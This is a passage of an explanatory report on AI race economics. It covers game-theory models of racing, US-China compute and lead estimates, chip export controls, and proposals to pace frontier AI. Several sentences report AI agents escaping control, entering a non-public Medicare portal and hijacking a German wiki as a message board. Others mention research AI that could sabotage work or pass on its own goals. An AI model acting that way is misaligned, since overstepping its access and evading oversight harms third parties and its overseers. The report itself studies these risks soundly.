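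Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, in which a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the safe pace until the rival catches up, it earns about 1.5 percent less over time than if it had raced throughout. That loss is small, but it is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, both firms would do better at the safe pace.

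This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would keep racing even if it knew the other had stopped. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the common argument for racing, that if "we" don't build AGI, "they" will. This argument is much weaker if "they" would stop when "we" did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

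Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show why such preferences might not be enough. In their model, a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that would never stop. Faster news does not always help, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

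Secrecy inside companies creates a similar problem. Suppose a company can hide a new AI model for six months, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. A company that secretly abandons the safe pace can then gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before anyone notices. Openness often helps in these models because firms can see when others hold back and do the same, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it was dangerous because teams learned when they were close. Openness is therefore more useful for supporting an agreement than for calming a race in which nobody intends to slow down.

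### What the winner gets

"Winning" can mean at least four things, and the models give very different results depending on which one is at stake.

The smallest advantage of being first is temporary profit. A company with the best model attracts customers and investment until a competitor releases a better one. A company that comes second loses money but can try again. A second advantage is the power to set standards. If thousands of businesses build their software around one company's models, or regulators copy its safety rules, that company may keep some influence after losing its technical lead.

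The prospect of military superiority makes being first more valuable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival advances. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. But the size of the military advantage is uncertain. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the second case, being first would protect a state much less.

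The largest possible prize is lasting dominance, in which the first developer uses its AI to improve so fast that nobody can catch up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, claims that an early lead brings compounding advantages that become impossible to overcome, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that criticises the case for racing. Recursive self-improvement could produce such an advantage, but distillation and theft make it harder to keep because they help followers catch up.

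In the example with teams A and B, a hostility of 0.3 or less leads to complete safety. Two companies competing for a year's profits might have hostility this low. If each team expects the winner to rule over the loser forever, hostility is closer to 1 and the risk is 70 percent, even though the teams' skills and the technology are the same.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds this kind of competition to his takeoff model. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

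*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Suppose there are three developers (*N* = 3); the monthly discount rate, *r*, is 0.25 percent; *κ*, which measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, is 0.075; and the winner's share of the industry's value, *π*, is one half. The threshold is then about 0.083. If a common rule bound all three developers, it would fall to 0.0025, because one of them would win the prize whatever their speed, and they would count the whole danger instead of a third of it.

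| Scenario | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers under a common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect who wins | 55 | 12% |
| Three developers, a head start matters half as much | 29 | 49% |
| Two developers | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers, as Gan assumes | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five developers | 15 | 81% |
| Three developers, a head start matters twice as much | 15 | 81% |

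Gan chose *κ* so that three racing developers would reproduce his full-speed scenario. The other rows show how much the outcome depends on the prize. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, racing still makes the outcome worse, but a common rule lowers the probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Safety requirements help less than expected if developers remain free to race. If every developer has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the developers didn't also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, using compute that had served customers. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit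 how fast they develop AI.

Publishing every discovery immediately would remove the race in this model, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would keep some findings secret or publish them late. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use whatever the companies did publish.

A smaller prize gives developers less reason to rush, but it can also mean that more developers' precautions matter. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner gains lasting dominance and can stop everyone else, so only its own precautions matter. If the winner's advantage is temporary, the losers go on to build dangerous systems too.

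### Leads and safety testing in practice

Public releases support Amodei's estimate that American frontier developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and its strong test results led Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, a little over three weeks later. Release dates are an imperfect measure, because a company may have a much better model it has not released.

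Leads have been short so far, which is somewhat reassuring because it makes lasting dominance look less likely. But it also means rivals are close, and several of the models predict the most corner-cutting on safety in close races. A developer could still gain a decisive lead later if AI begins to improve itself without human help.

There is some evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which could well explain part of the change. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, and developers do not publish comparable records that would settle the question.

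OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, published the same month, is clearer evidence about incentives. The framework, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, the rule made OpenAI's precautions depend partly on its rivals' behaviour.

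Companies sometimes accept delays even when their rivals are close, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped and Anthropic briefly did in November 2026.

Laboratory evidence suggests that falling behind may influence people's choices more than knowing the danger does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants' choices depended on their position in the race and on earlier play. The experiment did not support the expected difference between high and low risk. If company heads behave the same way, greater danger might not produce the restraint that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* predicts. But a company with lawyers, investors and a safety team may behave quite differently.

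### The case for a careful leader

If somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it may be better for a careful developer to be in front. That developer could use part of its lead to work on safety, and its example could lead others to behave better. Models of AI races give both ideas some support. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses more safety as its lead grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to caution, its competitors slow down too.

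Good practice has spread between companies before. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within the next eight months. A developer with no frontier models would probably have influenced those companies less. However, OpenAI's 2025 rule shows that lower standards can spread the same way.

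Gan estimates how much one company's restraint might reduce the risk. If one of three developers slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is substantial, but only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. It also requires the developer to give up the race, whereas the argument for a careful leader requires it to stay ahead.

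The main objection is that every developer can reason this way. OpenAI's founders worried about Google controlling AGI. Several senior OpenAI staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and Musk founded xAI after criticising both OpenAI and Google. Each new company gave its founders more influence over how AI would develop, but also gave the other developers another competitor.

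Suppose that a careless developer with no competitor would run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careful one would run a 10 percent risk. If the careful developer enters and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 15 percent. But if competition makes both of them rush, adding five percentage points to each one's risk, the average returns to 20 percent, the same as if the careful developer had never entered. Whether a careful developer's entry lowers the risk therefore depends on how much safer it is and how much its entry speeds up the others, and nobody has measured either.

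A careful leader also has to be willing to slow down and use its lead for safety research. A company that speeds up whenever a rival gets close will never have time for this, however good its intentions. Even if it does slow down, a lead of a few months is unlikely to provide the many years that Lifland thinks safety research needs.

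## What happens when the leader slows alone

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up but also less to copy. How soon a rival could overtake it depends on how that rival makes progress. Most of the debate is about the United States and China, because American law could slow every leading American developer at once without binding any Chinese one.

### How a follower catches up

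In Gan's model, a follower can advance in two ways. If F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, the follower's monthly progress is

dF_B/dt = *R* + *δ*(F − F_B)

- *R* is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve.
- *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, the flow of methods and capabilities from the leader through publication, imitation, distillation or theft. In Gan's scenario it is 10.6 percent.

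The second term falls to zero if the follower moves ahead, because it then has nobody to copy.

The follower in Gan's scenario starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because diffusion slows as the gap closes.

A simplified version with constant research speeds makes this easier to see. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace with the leader from six months behind, with a fifth of its progress coming from its own research. Once the leader stops, Gan's formula gives:

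| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Follower's speed compared with its old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower makes only six months' worth of progress over the whole year, so Lifland and colleagues expect pacing in the United States to slow China too.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for much longer. If it halves its speed, the gap shrinks towards 2.2 months of progress and stays there, and the follower also ends up at half its old speed. The follower overtakes only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research, which in this example runs at a fifth of the old pace. But the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 6.8, so the leader has less time to react if it has misjudged its rival.

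Nobody has measured the 81 percent. Gan calculated how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion for two of the AI Futures Project's judgments to be consistent. The project judged that the United States was four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. In the simplified model, a four-month lead implies a share of 94 percent, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent. If the lead is six months but China could catch up in eight, the share is only about 45 percent.

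### The lead in months and in chips

Other estimates of the American lead are similar. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months, near the lower end of Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese models trail by "several months or more". These estimates mostly compare released models, so they could be wrong if either side is holding back a much better model.

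The gap in compute is much wider. Avi Parrack of Forethought estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Wang says roughly seven times. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the US share of total capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six.

Satellite images provide some more direct evidence. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They used the size and number of its cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that it had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's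 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

A comparison of two sites can't establish the ratio between two countries, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China's main difficulty is the supply of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia, and think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, think China's advantage in electricity could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips, but it still has to make or buy enough of them.

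Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. They had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and were forecast to have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The forecast came before the United States tightened its rules in November. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's, so any estimate of China's compute depends heavily on whether it includes rented chips.

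### How compute changes the catch-up time

The follower in Gan's model is weaker than China appears to be. When the two developers have equally capable AI systems, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of compute, so a developer could reach that speed with only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

Gan also calculated catch-up times for stronger followers, all starting six months behind. The first four advance at the same initial speed, so those that do more of their own research rely less on diffusion. The last gets nothing from diffusion but is faster because it has as much compute as the leader.

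| Follower's own research speed compared with the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main scenario) | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 100% (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 |

If the follower and the leader have equal compute, the follower catches up in less than six months because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

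If China has one ninth of America's compute and uses it equally well, its own research runs at a third of the American speed. Gan's equations then give a catch-up time of about 8.4 months. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which implies about seven months. The 12 months in Gan's main scenario is therefore probably too optimistic, unless Chinese developers get much less research out of each chip.

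### Forethought's case for pacing

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines whether the United States could do it without endangering its national security. Parrack's version of pacing would slow research, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, but would let them continue to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that pacing seems compatible with national security because America's multiyear lead in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

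Part of the argument is that going as fast as possible may not save much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might be little or no slower overall. This is a good argument for slowing down by a few weeks, but not a reason to think that avoiding setbacks would make up for a slowdown of a year or more.

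Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which agrees with Gan's square-root rule. On this argument, the United States could give up part of its lead to work on safety and security, and then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute.

More compute also lets a country run more AI workers, in its military as well as its economy. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment as China. This assumes only one American research programme of that size. If five American companies each ran one, the ratio would be 13, which is still a very large advantage if the two countries' models are about equally good.

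One of three objections Parrack addresses is that China might pool its compute while American companies cannot. If five American companies split their country's compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as all of China's developers combined and, under the square-root rule, would do research about a third faster than they would. Pooling by China would greatly shrink the American advantage but not remove it. In reality, the American companies are unequal in size and use much of their compute to serve customers.

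A more serious objection is that export controls, on which the American compute advantage partly depends, might fail after the United States has slowed down. If China obtained a third as much compute as the United States, its catch-up time in Gan's model would fall below seven months. The United States might have a large enough lead to slow down at first, but not a year later.

The remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead, but Gan's equations suggest that it could regain it quickly. Suppose each country acts as a single developer, China has a ninth of the compute, and the United States halts for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period. China overtakes after about 8.4 months but then has nobody to copy. When the United States resumes, it has much more compute, and it regains the lead within two months and finishes the takeoff first. China would finish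 first only if the United States halted for more than about 29 months.

This is reassuring only if a brief Chinese lead does no lasting harm. China might use a few months of superiority in cyberattacks to steal American models or damage American data centres. The calculation also assumes that compute in both countries keeps doubling every six months.

Parrack also suggests that the United States could increase its lead by setting its research compute at twice China's. In Gan's model, that would work only if the United States stopped most diffusion. If China had a ninth of America's compute and diffusion continued at the rate that fits this case, China would close the gap unless the United States used about 3.4 times as much compute on research as China did. Parrack argues that pacing would give American companies time to improve their security, but also calls the lead "functionally illusory"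 if China can take most of it overnight, so the strategy depends on better security as well as allowing time for it.

### Lengthening the lead

A country that wants more time to slow down can make it harder for its rival to catch up. Restricting the rival's chips slows its own research. Preventing theft and distillation reduces diffusion. Gan estimates how much each would help when the leader pauses for as long as it can without being overtaken:

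| Measure | Catch-up time (months) | Probability of catastrophe after the longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 | 24% |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by 25 percent | 13.5 | 24% |
| Halve the rate of diffusion | 14.9 | 18% |

These probabilities cover both countries and depend on the assumption that the danger ends when either country completes the takeoff. The table doesn't show that security is a better investment than chip controls, because Gan doesn't model the cost or feasibility of either. The comparison also depends on where the follower's progress comes from. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. With an 8.4-month catch-up time, the same cut in own research still adds about 0.6 months, but a 10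 percent cut in diffusion adds only about 0.25.

The US government tightened its chip controls on November 19, 2026. Previous rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could use the same chips through data centres in other countries. BIS (2026), the US agency that enforces export controls, said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

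Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires suppliers to obtain a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip power, which equals only about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to certain American buyers.

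Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, trains them on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. It normally releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas access entirely. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Chinese company, Z.AI, may have to postpone GLM-5.5 from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

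If the prediction about Moonshot is right, the rule could lengthen the American lead considerably. But the prediction is an unnamed source's account of what the company expects in the worst case, and a longer interval between releases may not mean that research slows in proportion. American companies are also making distillation harder. Parekh describes the US as closing off smuggled chips, rented chips and American model outputs at once, and puts the resulting lead at nine months, up from between three and six. If Chinese progress does slow in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

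Anthropic supports tighter controls. Its policy paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States closes the loopholes and keeps its compute advantage. In the other, it does nothing and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic thinks the first scenario also offers the best chance of working with China on safety. The company has a commercial interest in these controls because they would hold back its competitors.

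### The case against slowing alone

Critics of a one-sided slowdown see several ways the lead could disappear faster than Gan's model predicts. One is that the United States might misjudge how far ahead it is. If it plans a nine-month halt because it thinks China needs 12 months to catch up, and China needs only seven, China will overtake it before the halt ends. The American government would be relying on estimates of unreleased models and computing clusters that China has strong reasons to hide.

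Export controls are also hard to enforce. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. He also said the company had built its Kimi K3 model through large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable model, switching access methods to avoid detection. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 had attracted attention for nearly matching the performance of leading American systems with comparatively little compute.

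Moonshot's success is a problem for anyone who wants to slow down alone, whether or not Kratsios is right. If he is right, the controls leaked and distillation can make up for a shortage of chips. If he is wrong, Moonshot did more of the work itself than American officials believe, and slowing American development would slow Moonshot less.

RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still match individual American models if it concentrates its resources. The chip shortage hurts China more when it tries to serve customers, support many companies or test many approaches. America's compute advantage may therefore lead to wider use of AI before it lengthens the country's lead in the best model.

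The theft of model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, could be worse than any of this. In Gan's equation, diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month, but a thief who copied the weights of the best American model would close the whole gap in a day. Theft could also happen without a slowdown, and Parrack thinks American developers are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state without help. But during a halt, there would be no newer American model to make the stolen one outdated within months, so China would have a model as good as America's best and could immediately start to improve it.

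*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes a broader argument against giving up the lead. Aschenbrenner expected the greatest danger to come from a close race during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself and each side is too afraid of the other to be careful. Every month of lead would then be valuable, because the leader could use it to work on safety. Someone who accepts this may want to slow down eventually but still oppose doing so now, because six months of lead used up in 2027 would not be available later, when the models might be much more dangerous.

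The effect of slowing alone depends on the size of the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the measures most safety advocates were requesting would cost only 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. The estimate is plausible for testing and reporting requirements, but it does not apply to the many years of slowdown Lifland thinks necessary. On the figures above, the United States could probably slow down by weeks or a few months and keep its lead. A halt of several years would require China to stop as well, which is why most people who favour one want a treaty.

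### Greater danger or a change of power

If China overtook the United States, a catastrophe would become more likely only if China were more reckless than the United States would have been at full speed. In the earlier example, the leader runs a 10 percent risk at full speed and a 5 percent risk if it slows down. If its rival would also run a 10 percent risk, slowing cannot raise the total above 10 percent, however likely the rival is to overtake. If the rival would run a 30 percent risk, slowing raises the total once the chance of being overtaken exceeds one fifth.

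Amodei believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He wrote in September that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and concluded that American developers could slow down only by the length of their lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. American companies have not set a very good example either. By Parrack's account, OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board.

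Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. This assumption turns out to be important, as does another about when the danger ends. In Gan's main case, the first country to complete the takeoff removes the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. In the alternative, each country remains dangerous until it has completed its own takeoff. The probabilities of a catastrophe anywhere are:

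| When the danger ends | Follower's safety progress | Both countries race | Leader pauses for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| When either country finishes | Half the leader's normal rate | 80% | 29% |
| When both have finished | Half the leader's normal rate | 99% | 94% |
| When both have finished | The leader's normal rate | 94% | 62% |
| When both have finished | Half the normal rate, plus half of what the leader learns | 94% | 47% |

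A one-sided pause lowers the risk in every row, though some other domestic rules raise it when a rival keeps racing. But the pause lowers the risk very little if China's systems remain dangerous after the United States has finished and China's safety research stays weak. In that case the leader could reduce the risk much more by sharing what it learns about safety, even with its rival. Some safety methods also make models more useful, however, so sharing them could speed up the rival.

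The first row depends on an enormous concentration of power, because one country's success would end the danger from the other's AI only if it could stop or neutralise a rival superpower's most advanced systems. Someone who expects the United States to do this may think an American victory is the safest outcome, while people in China may well see it as the disaster they most want to avoid.

A change of leader can also be very harmful without causing a loss of control over AI. Amodei fears that China could militarily dominate democracies, for instance with AI-controlled drones. Bauschard replies that a lead in AI models does not translate so directly into military power, since building drones also requires minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. A lead could be decisive in one field, such as cyberattacks, and make little difference in another. How much it matters also depends on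 whether it lasts weeks or years.

People who think permanent domination by a rival would be nearly as bad as extinction have a consistent reason to oppose slowing alone, even if they believe Chinese developers would be just as careful. They may think reducing the risk of losing control of AI doesn't justify making a rival more likely to win the race. People who care mainly about keeping humans in control should accept a larger chance of being overtaken, as long as the new leader would be reasonably safe.

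Protecting the American lead also carries risks. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage American AI development if they thought US companies were close to AGI. Chip controls could make such actions more likely by convincing Beijing that it will never catch up. Slowing frontier AI development in the US might reduce the pressure on Beijing to act quickly, but only if Chinese leaders could see the slowdown and did not suspect that the research was continuing in secret.

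## How the form of a slowdown changes its effect

Whether a slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe depends partly on what it restricts. In Gan's scenario with a rival that keeps racing, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if the leader races too. One way of slowing the leader lowers this to 41 percent and another raises it to 97 percent, although both delay the leader by a year or slightly more.

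### What each rule restricts

Most proposals rely on one or more of five rules:

| Rule | What it restricts | What can keep growing |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All work on improving frontier models | The stock of chips |
| Cap on research compute | The share of compute for capability research | Total compute, and research along with it |
| Waiting period | The use of new models in AI research | Chips, methods and the models themselves |
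| Monthly risk limit | Any activity that would push the estimated risk above the limit | Everything, as long as the estimate stays below the limit |
| Safety case | Use of a model whose developer cannot show that it is safe | Everything, as long as auditors accept the developer's argument |

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes unconditional rules, which apply whatever people learn about a model's dangers, from conditional ones, which take effect only after a certain result in a risk assessment or capability test. Pauses, caps and waiting periods are usually unconditional, while risk limits and safety cases are conditional.

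A full pause is the easiest rule to write. Lifland and colleagues regard it as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets companies train models again.

A cap usually limits the share of a company's compute that can go to capability research, so the permitted amount grows as the company buys more chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for this research. If a rule cut that to 15 percent and the company's compute doubled every six months, it would have as much compute for research as before in about 13 months. An absolute cap would be much stricter because it would not rise as the company grew. Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) includes one such option, which is to limit research to 10 percent of what companies spend on compute at the end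 of 2026.

Compute floors limit capability research indirectly, by setting minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research. Lifland and colleagues give the example of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.

A waiting period lets a developer train a new model but keeps it out of AI research for a set time. The version in Amodei's November essay, which Lifland quotes, would last 60 to 90 days at first and apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. A government agency could extend it. Amodei wants to distinguish routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from AI that builds its own successor without human understanding. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a lag of nine months. They expect a second benefit from the lag, because it would delay the point at which AI doing the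 research could sabotage that research or pass its own goals to the next model.

The last two rules depend on a judgment of how dangerous a model is. Under a monthly risk limit, independent assessors estimate the probability that a company will cause a catastrophe that month, and the company has to slow down if the estimate exceeds, say, 1 percent. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find it unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their objections.

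### How much delay each rule buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from several of these measures. Larsen and Dean give the figure for the cap, and Lifland gives the others:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent cap on research compute from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About 1 year |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
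| | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout the takeoff period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

All these figures are very uncertain. Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate and say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer waiting period, he assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model. He calls this assumption generous, and it goes further than Amodei's proposal. He thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

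Gan's equations provide a partial check on the cap. If a developer cuts capability research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute at the start of the takeoff period, the period ends about nine months later than it otherwise would, close to Larsen and Dean's figure of a year. This agreement is only weak support because Gan took several of his inputs from the AI Futures Project.

Delaying a training run has so little effect because research continues during the delay. The developer can spend the six weeks improving its methods and data with help from its best existing models, then train a better model than it would have trained in November. Lifland calls these unused improvements a "software overhang", another name for the algorithmic overhang discussed earlier. He adds that a rival could steal the methods before the developer uses them.

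A waiting period delays each new model's use in research, so its successor also arrives late. The effect grows during takeoff because a model that is a few months old falls further behind the newest one as progress speeds up. On Gan's full-speed path, using a three-month-old model instead of the newest one would slow research by about 9 percent in month 3 and 69 percent at the end. This helps explain why Lifland expects a longer delay to the automation of office work than to the earlier automation of AI research.

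Anthropic has adopted the two smallest measures in the table, the 14-day waiting period and the six-week training delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

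Lifland estimates that the 14-day waiting period will delay dangerous AI several times as much as the six-week training delay, if Anthropic keeps the waiting period throughout takeoff. Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose customers by releasing late, but it gives up little of its technical position if the delay sets back its capabilities by only a few days. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. The training delay could still reduce risk if staff use the six weeks well.

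### Fixing the delay or fixing the danger

A regulator has to write the rules without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan shows that under a cap or compute floors, that productivity affects the danger but not the date AI arrives. A risk ceiling, Gan's version of the monthly risk limit, fixes the highest permitted danger, so the arrival date varies instead.

The dates can vary widely. Gan sets the ceiling so that it delays development by up to 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes. If it is half as productive, the same ceiling requires a delay of 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. A regulator who expected a one-year slowdown could therefore face a choice between abandoning the ceiling and letting a rival overtake.

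Compute floors that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research delay the end of the takeoff period by 12 months in every case. But if safety research achieves nothing, they raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer with each dangerous model. Gan also tests a 21-month lag on the models that developers use for research, which raises the probability by 16.8 points if safety research is useless. The lag does more harm than the floors because it adds most of its delay late in the takeoff period, when the models are most dangerous.

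Gan then varied how safety research works, for example by making it more productive as models improve, and adjusted each rule to suit. Across ten versions, compute floors lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moved research compute into safety lowered it by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranged from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24, the best and worst results of any rule, and the lag's from a fall of 36 to a rise of 12. Rules that add safety research early are therefore a better choice for someone who doesn't know which version is right. Late delay does well mainly if the later research is much more productive or if the danger continues after the takeoff period.

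### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A regulator may want to promise both that the danger will stay below a limit and that the slowdown will end before a rival can overtake. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for both promises to hold.

The ceiling in his scenario is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline is that the leader must reach every level of capability no more than 12 months later than at full speed. The calculation has four steps:

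1. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model of the takeoff period in the world would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe would be likely within weeks. This is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety knowledge *S* multiplies the hazard by e^(−*S*), so the developer needs at least ln 57 ≈ 4.05 units of it.
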